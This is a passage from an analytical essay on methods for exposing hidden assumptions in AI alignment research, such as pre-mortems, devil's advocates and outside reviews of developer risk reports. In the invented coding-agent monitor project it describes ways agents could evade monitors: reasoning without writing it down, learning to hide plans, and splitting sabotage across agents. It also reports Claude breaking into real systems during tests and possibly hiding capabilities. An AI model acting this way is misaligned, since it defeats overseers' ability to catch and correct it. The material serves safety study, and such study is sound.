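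Drexler later acknowledged that language models made general agents look easier to build than he had thought. His prediction about automated research has held up better, because developers already use language models to help train other language models, which resembles his picture more than it resembles a single program improving itself. Both predictions came from the same redescription of the problem, which gave no way to tell which one was more reliable.

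### Values as more than preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on philosophy, economics and psychology to question how the field represents human values. It identifies four theses and argues that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. The first is that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent. The second is that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, and that researchers should design and analyse AI by this standard. The third is that an AI is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences, and the fourth is that it is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences.

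The first thesis appears in the mathematics that developers use to learn from human feedback. A common model says that the probability of choosing an option c is

P(c) ∝ e^(β E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a rater compares an answer worth 1 with an answer worth 0. If β is 0, the rater chooses at random. If β is 1, the rater picks the better answer about 73% of the time, and if β is 5, more than 99% of the time.

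The model treats mistakes as noise, but psychologists have found that people make systematic mistakes, such as misjudging small probabilities. Worse, choices alone can't reveal what someone wants. If we reverse the sign of β and of every utility, the formula gives exactly the same probabilities. The same data therefore fit both a rater who wants good answers and usually picks them and one who wants bad answers and usually fails to pick them. The second rater is absurd, but we can't rule them out without an assumption about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a general preference for simpler explanations isn't enough to do so.

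Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values can't be measured on one scale. For instance, a person may be unable to rank a career in music against one in medicine. If the two had equal utility, a slightly higher salary in medicine would lead the person to choose medicine, but often it doesn't. They propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as the standards for a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards.

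A defender of current practice can keep the method without holding that values are preferences. Developers could ask raters which of two answers a good assistant would give, and fit the same formula to the replies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could accept much of this, since they allow that reward learning suits narrow tasks, and they object that developers confuse judgements about a particular standard with overall preferences. The remaining disagreement is about what to ask raters and how widely to apply the resulting score, which is more practical than the question of whether values are preferences.

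Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their arguments relatively brief and say they don't aim to settle any one thesis. They acknowledge that rational choice theory, the source of the first thesis, has been "wildly successful" in the social sciences. The four theses weren't entirely hidden, because critics had been disputing them since at least 2018. The paper contributed by putting them side by side and showing that everyday practice still relied on them.

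### People from outside the field

Researchers who adopt another discipline's vocabulary still choose which parts to borrow. A more thorough approach is to recruit people who already think differently. Adam Shimi tried this in 2022 with Refine, a research incubator that Conjecture hosted and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for. According to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), newcomers found conceptual alignment research hard to enter, and the mentoring available steered them towards a few existing directions. Refine would offer little teaching and a lot of feedback on participants' own ideas.

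Shimi aimed to produce researchers with "their own radically different agendas", and in *What I Learned Running Refine* he scored the result as zero out of five. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the last wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

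By other measures the programme did well. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and all five said they would highly recommend Refine. Several alignment researchers thought the participants understood the alignment problem deeply by the end, though some participants had already worked in the field.

Shimi mainly blamed his own choices. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, whose communities already supplied many alignment researchers, so he was never going to get a linguist or a sociologist. Refine therefore wasn't much of a test of outsiders, and it was also very small. Even if each participant had a one-in-five chance of producing a radically new agenda, which would be an excellent rate, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

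He also thought participants should have started with a broad overview of existing research and exercises in finding holes in models of alignment. This would probably have made their ideas more useful to the field. But newcomers who first study how the field sees the problem may also pick up its assumptions. A programme could reduce this risk by having participants write down what puzzles them before the overview.

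Shimi eventually doubted the goal of producing new researchers with new agendas. He decided that it left the hard question of how to solve alignment to somebody else. He planned no second group and returned to working on that question directly.

The closest comparison is PIBBSS, which ran a three-month summer fellowship in 2022 for people with graduate-level research experience in fields such as evolutionary biology, brain science, economics and law. Experienced alignment researchers mentored the fellows. The organizers were betting that these fields already had knowledge about intelligent behaviour that alignment researchers could use. Shimi credited PIBBSS with recruiting a more varied group than his, but said it too had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. A later programme, AFFINE, held an intensive retreat on finding new ways to frame the problem.

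Refine is unusual because Shimi stated a demanding target and then reported missing it. Most other evidence for redescription consists of examples that critics chose to illustrate a point. These examples show that new terms can reveal a premise, but not how often redescription produces only a new vocabulary, since few people would publish that result. A fair test would compare the premises one group finds by redescribing the problem with those a similar group finds when told simply to think hard, using judges who don't know which list is which.

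### Assumptions that come with a new description

A redescription replaces one set of assumptions with another, and the new set may be harder to notice because it has just proved useful. Agre found this in his own programs. He and Chapman had rejected the idea of a mind that plans from a complete model of the world, but both programs represented their worlds from above, as if from an infinite distance. In one, the simulated blocks had their names written on them, so the program never had to work out which block was which. *Making AI Philosophical Again* objected more fundamentally that Agre was still trying to program an account of human existence that no program can capture, and so still treated the human being as a machine.

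The word "service" has a similar problem because it suggests something limited that a customer requests and that stops when the job is done. These properties would make AI services safe, so the name makes it easy to assume what Drexler needed to show. Grietzer was more open and described a hidden assumption in his own view. His emphasis on companies and governments assumes that advanced AI will be at least minimally controllable, because otherwise what those institutions wanted wouldn't matter much.

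Alignment can also be described in terms from economics. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) restates it as a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another to act on its behalf. This makes it natural to ask for whom an AI is aligned and what must be given up to align it, which the word "aligned" alone leaves out. But economists usually study agents such as employees, who already have their own interests when they are hired, whereas developers shape an AI's goals during training, possibly without knowing what goals they have produced. Someone who borrows the economic model without adjusting it may therefore focus too much on incentives and too little on where the AI's goals came from.

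Using two unrelated descriptions helps, because a premise that seems natural in one may be impossible to state in the other. Agre eventually settled on a more demanding approach, in which a critic who thinks a project rests on a mistake works out what trouble the mistake should cause, then looks for that trouble in the technical work. For instance, a critic who thinks "belief" is the wrong word for anything inside a language model might expect a detector of its beliefs to fail when someone rephrases the questions, which researchers can check. If the trouble doesn't appear, Agre suggested asking whether vague language or the design of the experiment has hidden it. That is sometimes the right question, but a critic who always asks it will never have to give up the criticism.

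## Pre-mortems and explaining failure in advance

Agre's critic has to suspect a mistake before looking for the trouble it causes. In a pre-mortem, team members imagine that their project has failed and work back to the causes, so they don't need to suspect any particular premise beforehand. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise, which takes an hour or two. It is popular in project management, but researchers have run few experiments on it.

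### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes five steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep quiet about.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all.
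5. The project manager later goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on an earlier book by Klein, adds practical detail. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and sees a disaster so embarrassing that the team members no longer speak to each other, but the ball doesn't show the cause. Everyone then spends three minutes writing down possible causes. The team deals with the two or three worst problems first, leaves the rest for another meeting, and rereads the list every three or four months.

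Klein gives two reasons why this should work better than asking what might go wrong. The first is that people who worry about a plan usually still assume it will succeed, which limits the problems they consider. If they take failure as certain, they have to explain it, and they think of more explanations.

The second reason is social. Doubters often stay silent during planning because they don't want to seem disloyal, but in a pre-mortem the leader has asked for criticism, so finding a flaw becomes a way to show insight. McDermott (2023) remembers feeling pressure in one of Klein's early sessions to say something clever enough to prove she belonged. Two decades later, Klein asked a class she attended for comments on the agenda in the ordinary way. Nobody spoke, although she had noticed oddities in the order of events.

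Klein's examples mostly illustrate the social reason. In one, a team was preparing software for military planners, and a member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. Bringing this up was valuable to the project, but people in the room already knew both the problem and the solution. When nobody on a team has doubted a premise, permission to speak doesn't help, and the team has to rely on imagination alone.

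### A pre-mortem on an invented project

Suppose six researchers plan to spend two years building a monitor for coding agents, AI systems that write and change software. The monitor is a language model that reads an agent's written reasoning and raises an alarm if the agent seems to be planning sabotage. In the first year, the researchers will order agents to sabotage code, then train the monitor on the results. In the second, they will test the monitor on newer agents and give it to an AI company.

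The leader announces that the two years are up. An agent has planted a back door in the company's software, nobody caught it in time, and the company has dropped the monitor. After some silent writing, the team has a list of reasons. Klein's procedure stops at reasons and repairs, so the middle column below adds the premise that each reason brings to light:

| Reason for the failure | Hidden premise | Change to the plan |
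|---|---|---|
| Newer agents did much of their thinking without writing it down | Agents will keep writing out what they are about to do | Test every new model; if its reasoning reveals fewer than 80% of known sabotage attempts, examine the code instead |
| Agents wrote openly about sabotage we had ordered, but not about sabotage they chose | The two kinds of sabotage look alike | Build a separate test from agents that had an incentive to cheat but no order to |
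| Engineers stopped reading the alarms | Somebody will investigate every alarm | Ask the company how many alarms it can check, and design for that number |
| The company trained its agents to avoid alarms, and they learned to hide their plans | The company will use the monitor only to watch | Measure what such training does to detection, and get the company to agree not to do it |
| Our grant ended after fourteen months | Nothing has to be useful before the second year | Deliver a rough version in month nine |

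The predicted failure from false alarms could change the whole design. If the agents make 20,000 harmless code changes a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1.5% of them, the engineers get 300 false alarms a day. If they can investigate only 40, the monitor must flag no more than 0.2% of harmless changes, and the team has to find out how much real sabotage it misses at that setting. But the premise about ordered sabotage probably deserves attention first, since all the training data depends on it.

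The team could still overlook a premise that all six members share, for example that a single agent plans the whole act of sabotage. If several agents each contributed a harmless-looking piece, the plan might not appear in any one agent's reasoning. A fraud investigator might think of this sooner than an AI researcher. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a report by contractors at US nuclear sites, recommends inviting such "wild card" members from outside the project.

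The team could also repeat the exercise in month twelve. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, proposes a "midmortem" halfway through a project, because an earlier study of eight task forces found that they changed how they worked at about that point and were hard to influence afterwards. Dickinson's own evidence is only feedback from 14 business students. A simpler reason for an AI project to do this is that the models it was designed around will be out of date by then.

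### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein's article cites one study, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already occurred increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%." The word "correctly" appears to be a mistake. According to Collins's *The premortem*, the study varied whether people imagined that an event had certainly happened or only considered that it might happen. Those who treated it as certain gave about 30% more reasons, but the researchers didn't assess how good the reasons were.

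Suppose a team would ordinarily list ten reasons its plan might fail, four of which point to real weaknesses. With 30% more, it lists thirteen. If the three extra reasons are as good as the others, the team finds about one more real weakness, but if they are padding, it only has a longer list to sort through. The 1989 result is compatible with both possibilities.

The stronger claim spread anyway. EFCOG's report cites Klein's article for the statement that studies have shown an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. The report's own data cover 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. These produced 1,232 risks, or about 32 per roughly three-hour session. In projects that later compiled a formal risk register, the pre-mortems had already identified 74% of the entries (313 of 425).

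That share is less impressive than it sounds because the pre-mortem always came first. It had already found the obvious risks, and later reviews could add only what it had missed. The report also says that other methods produce a fraction as many risks in the same time, but gives no figures for them. 40% of the risks from pre-mortems received the lowest grade for seriousness, which the number of risks per session doesn't reflect.

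### Direct tests

The best-known experiment is by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, who asked 178 university students in 2010 to evaluate a plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Some did a pre-mortem. Others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a general critique, or were in a control group. Collins reports that the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

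Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, found a similar effect with 53 students and a plan for changing university passwords after a security breach. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence than students who imagined it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. The reported effect was 0.81 standard deviations, which is large by the usual standards of psychology. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a pre-mortem alone and doing it in a group, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

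Nobody tested the students' plans, so we can't tell whether the students were overconfident, though people often describe the results as a reduction in overconfidence. Psychologists have found that explaining how an event could happen makes it seem more likely, whatever its real chances. A pre-mortem might therefore lower confidence in a good plan about as much as in a bad one. An experiment could check this by giving some teams a good plan and others a plan with a known flaw, then comparing how much a pre-mortem lowers each group's confidence.

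Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* came closer to testing whether pre-mortems find the right problems. He gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to replace a torpedo's contact fuse with one that would detonate it near its target. They worked in teams of four to six for 45 minutes, some using a pre-mortem and others brainstorming. The plan came from a historical case, so a panel of senior academics could compare each team's list with the unlikely but serious problems that had occurred.

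Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams found more of those problems, identified more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible, and made better changes to the plan. The first result is the most relevant to finding hidden assumptions, because the problems to be found were fixed before the teams began. However, the study used only one scenario and, given the team size, compared at most 25 teams.

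It's also unclear which part of the procedure produces the benefit. In a pre-mortem, people write alone, take turns to speak, and reason backwards from an outcome, and each of these may help by itself. *Comparing the Outcomes of Nominal Group, Round Robin and Open Discussion Fraud Brainstorming Techniques* describes a field experiment with 2,614 auditors working for 150 clients. None of the auditors had to imagine a failure, but those who used a nominal group (in which people first write alone) or a round robin (in which they take turns) identified more distinct fraud risks than those who used open discussion. They also planned larger increases in audit hours, which suggests that the additional risks affected their decisions.

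Reasoning backwards may also help when the imagined outcome is not a failure. *Backward planning* reports four experiments in which people who planned a task from its completion back to the start predicted that it would take longer than people who planned forwards did. In the one experiment that measured bias, their predictions were also less biased.

A fair test of the pre-mortem would therefore have both groups write alone and take turns, and tell only one group that the project had failed. In an earlier trial, *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions on Auditors' Generation of Material Frauds* (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009) had 111 auditors look for possible frauds. Dickinson reports that a pre-mortem beat brainstorming on the number and quality of the risks. This doesn't settle the question either, because silent writing could explain part of the advantage if the brainstorming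 auditors were just talking among themselves.

Few trials have measured whether people perform better after a pre-mortem. *Premortem light* reports one with about 50 US Army cadets, whose teams used a short pre-mortem on half of a series of challenges and their usual way of checking plans on the other half. With the pre-mortem, they made fewer errors, got stuck on one approach less often, and took no longer overall. Comparing each team with itself partly makes up for the small sample.

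### Blaming failure on bad luck

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found a side effect that matters a great deal for this use. They ran three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set health goals, or tried to solve anagrams. Some participants imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Participants could then try to improve their results, for example by doing more research.

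As in the earlier experiments, the pre-mortem reduced confidence, most clearly when compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failing were more inclined to blame things they couldn't control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than their own skill or effort, and they were no more likely than the others to take action.

Some of this blame may have been accurate. Somebody who predicts a basketball series can't prevent an injury, so "bad luck" is a reasonable explanation for a wrong prediction. It is less convincing from somebody who sets a health goal and expects to miss it. The people in these studies also had no colleagues working with them who might challenge a convenient excuse. In a study of 187 undergraduates that Dickinson summarizes, teams that did a pre-mortem took steps early to improve their results. The two findings may not conflict, because students with a whole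 term had more chance to act than people in an online study.

A research team could easily explain an imagined failure in the same self-serving way, by blaming a funder who lost interest, a rival who published first, or a change in the models. Each of these could happen, but none requires the team to reconsider its methods. The team should still allow outside causes, because some load-bearing assumptions are about the outside world. For each one, it can ask what in its plan depended on the event not happening. In the invented project, "our grant ended" sounds like bad luck until the team asks this and sees that it had scheduled nothing useful for the first year, which it can change.

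### Scenarios of AI catastrophe

AI safety researchers have already written many accounts of imagined failures. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described two. In one, society becomes very good at pursuing whatever it can measure and gradually loses the ability to pursue what it can't. In the other, AI systems that seek influence spread unnoticed until many of them fail at once. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story with two endings, in one of which AI wipes out humanity. The project mostly worked forwards, asking what would happen next, so the story is less like a pre-mortem, which starts from the failure and works backwards, than that ending suggests.

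Such scenarios make a vague danger specific enough to argue about, but they usually explain how the world as a whole fails. In a pre-mortem, people explain why one plan failed even though they carried it out. A reader could finish either scenario convinced that AI is dangerous and still have no reason to doubt their own agenda, which may not appear in the story. A polished scenario also follows one chain of events, while a pre-mortem produces a list of separate causes, including dull ones such as alarms that nobody reads.

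Researchers can turn a scenario into a pre-mortem by adding their own work to it. The monitoring team could suppose that Christiano's first future has arrived and that every company uses its monitor. It would then have to explain where the monitor should have helped and why it didn't. One answer is that companies treated a low number of alarms as proof of safety and adjusted their agents until the number fell. The team would see that it had assumed the alarm count would remain a good measure of safety after companies began trying to reduce it.

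There seems to be no published account of an AI safety team running a pre-mortem on its own research agenda and reporting what it changed. The closest is *Planning 101*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which recommends an exercise called Murphyjitsu for finding and fixing the ways a plan might fail. Many AI safety researchers read that forum, so some have probably tried the exercise, but the post is about planning in general. Pre-mortems have a longer record in defence, but even there the evidence of their use is often someone's recollection. For example, Miller, who led an outside team that reviewed US military concepts from 2002 to 2007, recalls that the team learned something new from every pre-mortem in a couple of dozen reviews.

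AI safety teams may well run pre-mortems privately. Klein asks participants to list reasons for failure that they would normally be too tactful to mention, and few teams would want to publish that list while applying for money to carry out the plan.

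## Devil's advocates and outside reviewers

In a pre-mortem, a whole team criticizes its plan. A team can also make criticism one member's job, or show the plan to someone who had no part in writing it. For centuries the Catholic Church appointed an official, popularly called the devil's advocate, to argue against declaring a candidate a saint. Management researchers have tested versions of this role since the 1970s, mostly on students and managers working through business problems. More recently, AI companies have let outsiders review their arguments that their models pose little risk.

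### Four ways to arrange an objection

In the invented honesty agenda, the team's leader could appoint a devil's advocate, a member who attacks the plan whatever they privately think of it. The advocate only has to find faults.

Dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason proposed in 1969, requires a second team to build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. The team might assume that training teaches the model to write whatever labellers approve of, and design a project that would still be worth doing in that case. The two teams then debate their assumptions before they settle on a plan. Cosier considered the need to specify an alternative the fundamental difference between this method and devil's advocacy, and thought devil's advocacy might bring the same benefits without it. The extra work may still be worthwhile for shared premises, because people have to write a premise down before they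 can reverse it, while a devil's advocate can complain about noisy labels and stop there.

A sincere dissenter thinks the plan is wrong, perhaps because they doubt that language models have beliefs to report. An independent reviewer works outside the team, may start with no opinion, and needs access to the evidence, such as the training data and the model's test answers.

### Experiments on assigned conflict

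Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, put 120 MBA students into groups of four to work on a business case. Some groups used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and the rest talked until they reached a consensus. Both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the decision and more eager to keep working together, which matters for a research team that will work together for years.

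This experiment is unusually relevant because few others measure the assumptions themselves, but it is small. Thirty groups leave about ten for each method, so a difference between two methods has to reach roughly 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Studies of this size tend to miss moderate effects and overestimate the ones they find.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either conflict method produced better assumptions and recommendations than their average member, but consensus groups didn't. This is a modest result, because a group could beat its average member by adopting its best member's answer. The results don't seem limited to students. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and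 Consensus Approaches*, compared the methods among fast-rising middle managers and again found that the conflict methods led to better decisions than consensus.

It is less clear which conflict method is better. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry gave the best long-term position, and, contrary to earlier experiments, participants liked it more than the alternatives. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis supports devil's advocacy. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize it as finding that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, concluded that past research favoured both techniques over "expert-based" approaches, in which people receive a recommendation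 without any organized challenge to it. Such approaches are easier to outperform than a good open discussion, which many research teams already have.

The groups in these experiments were similar in size to research teams and also had to choose a plan under uncertainty. But the students had no funding or reputation tied to the answer, so they lost nothing by dropping an assumption. They could also judge most objections from the written case, while a research team may need months of experiments to learn whether an objection is right. And a written case has no later outcome, so raters have to judge an assumption by how reasonable it looks. If they learned from the same business courses as the students, a false premise they all shared would have looked reasonable to the raters too.

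### Sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that role-play could reproduce the effects of real disagreement. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate role. People who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those who faced any of the role-players. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate led people to think of further arguments for what they already believed. A plausible explanation is that people don't expect an actor to change their minds, so they treat the exercise as practice in defending their views. These experiments measured how much and how well people thought, not whether the group made the right decision.

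In a 2002 experiment, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one of them disagreed. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. The researchers recorded whether each group looked mainly for information that supported its favourite option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. This suggests that an AI safety team should look for a colleague who actually doubts the plan before assigning someone to argue against it.

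Disagreement looks less helpful in studies of existing teams than in experiments. De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of teams at work and found a correlation of about −0.23 between disagreement over the task and team performance. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2017), a meta-analysis of 78 articles, likewise found that firms had not yet benefited from differences of opinion among senior managers. Correlations like these can't show that dissent harms performance, because teams that are already failing have more to argue about. Disagreement about the work also turns into personal conflict more easily in a real team than among strangers in an experiment. The experiments therefore support using sincere dissent to widen a group's thinking, but they don't show that more arguing makes a team better.

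### Public critics

Critics outside an organization are often sincere, and they don't have to work alongside the people they criticize. Stephen Casper's complaint about missing baselines in sparse autoencoder research is one example. Public criticism of whole organizations tends to mix disputes about premises with disputes about conduct.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange from October 2026 in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed at odds with its stated concern for safety. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, a new safety policy that dropped the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop, and a letter in which the company told Congress that a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later retreated from that letter.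 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled three of the nine better, including the letter, and defended the rest as ordinary business or necessary flexibility.

Amodei traced much of the disagreement to a premise he has held for years, that a company can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. Calvin's criticism brought this premise into the open but didn't change it. Amodei defended it by listing safety measures that had cost Anthropic a lot commercially. The list is good evidence of sincerity, but supporting the premise would require evidence that Anthropic's actions made rivals more careful, and that this outweighed the effect of its presence in speeding up the race. Amodei gave way on the letter but kept the strategy, as Quine might have predicted.

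A narrower critique can be easier to act on. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automating AI research. METR found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. Few public critics get comparable access, and without it METR might have been unable to tell whether the argument was weak or just badly explained.

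### METR's review of the misalignment argument

Anthropic started publishing such arguments as practice for obligations it might take on later. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

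By August 2026, Anthropic's argument about misalignment had grown to eight numbered claims, set out in its *Risk Report* (2026). They include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Another is that the company's list of threats is good enough. This format helps reviewers because they can reject a particular claim and still accept the conclusion.

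In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

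It might seem not to matter why the risk is low as long as it is. A simplified calculation shows why it does. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, enough capability to do the harm, and safeguards that fail:

risk = P(misaligned) × P(capable, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, if both)

With invented numbers, a company and its reviewers could agree on the risk today and disagree sharply about the next model:

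| | Misaligned | Capable | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, current model | 2% | 50% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Reviewers, current model | 20% | 2% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Company, next model | 2% | 50% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Reviewers, next model | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

The company can release the next model without worry, while the reviewers think the risk has risen 25-fold. They also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Anyone who relies on limited capabilities needs good tests for hidden capabilities, and better safeguards before the limits disappear. In assumption-based planning terms, limited capability is a load-bearing assumption, and a very vulnerable one because developers are spending enormous sums to make models more capable.

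The table simplifies the disagreement. Anthropic's argument also relied partly on the models' limited capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledged that the models might be hiding some of their capabilities. The absence of a catastrophe can't show who had the better reasons, because we would expect no catastrophe under either account.

The capability premise already looks weaker. METR relied partly on it in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when the models were Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A year later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on July 15. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

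### How often anyone checks

Most alignment research gets no review of this kind. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers: four on training models from human feedback, three on safety testing, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, so alignment researchers seem much better at admitting doubts than at getting someone else to investigate them.

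Navaie presents this as a pilot. He found no cases in ten papers, but with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval still runs up to 27.8%. He also coded all the papers himself, so nobody knows whether another reader would have agreed. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, is under way. A more basic problem is that a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself, because other researchers have to read it first. For example, the 2025 tests of sparse autoencoders independently checked earlier claims, but someone coding only the original papers would miss them. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence that researchers publish before outsiders have checked their work than that outsiders never check it.

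Navaie proposes a code of practice with eight principles. Researchers making a major safety claim would have to commission at least one independent, hostile replication, and would publish critics' reports alongside the paper. They would also keep a register of uncertainties, and say what they were withholding, why, and how a reviewer could get access. The code also recommends devil's advocates, though Nemeth's results suggest that the hostile replication would be more effective. In a trial on eight papers, coders scored the principles fairly consistently (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The trial shows that people can apply the code, but not that following it makes research more reliable.

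### Access, independence and money

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions. Anthropic announced that month in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reviewers had greater access and saw extensive private data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgement on much of what mattered, whereas they could compare the October review with the public version of the report it discussed.

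*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published in September and informed by Cotra's work at METR, argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify. It says outside investigators should mainly produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the investigators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Heavy redaction removes much of this protection, even when there are good reasons for it.

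Preparing material for an outside reviewer can expose a hidden assumption before the reviewer has reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests, and found three. The tests' designers had wrongly believed that the model had no internet connection, and the company then wrongly assumed that its search covered every transcript with internet access. While collecting material for METR, an outside reviewer, Anthropic's staff found a set of transcripts they had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

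Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people for the job, and that any power it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's reports partly answers these concerns, since a reviewer beholden to Anthropic would probably have been less critical. But METR agreed in all of these reviews that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when it concludes that a model is too dangerous and Anthropic wants to release it.

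Shared background is a separate problem from loyalty. Reviewers who are willing to criticize a company may still overlook premises they share with its staff because they all trained in the same small field. Anthropic's August report even includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can hardly count as an outside opinion on whether Claude is safe.

Money is the easiest of these problems to study. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but it disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version (METR, 2026). An unpaid reviewer has one less motive to please the company, but still depends on it for access and on donors for funding.

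The best evidence on how to pay reviewers comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year field experiment on environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, but random assignment needs a good number of qualified reviewers, and rechecking whether a model is misaligned is harder than rechecking a factory's emissions.

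## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree

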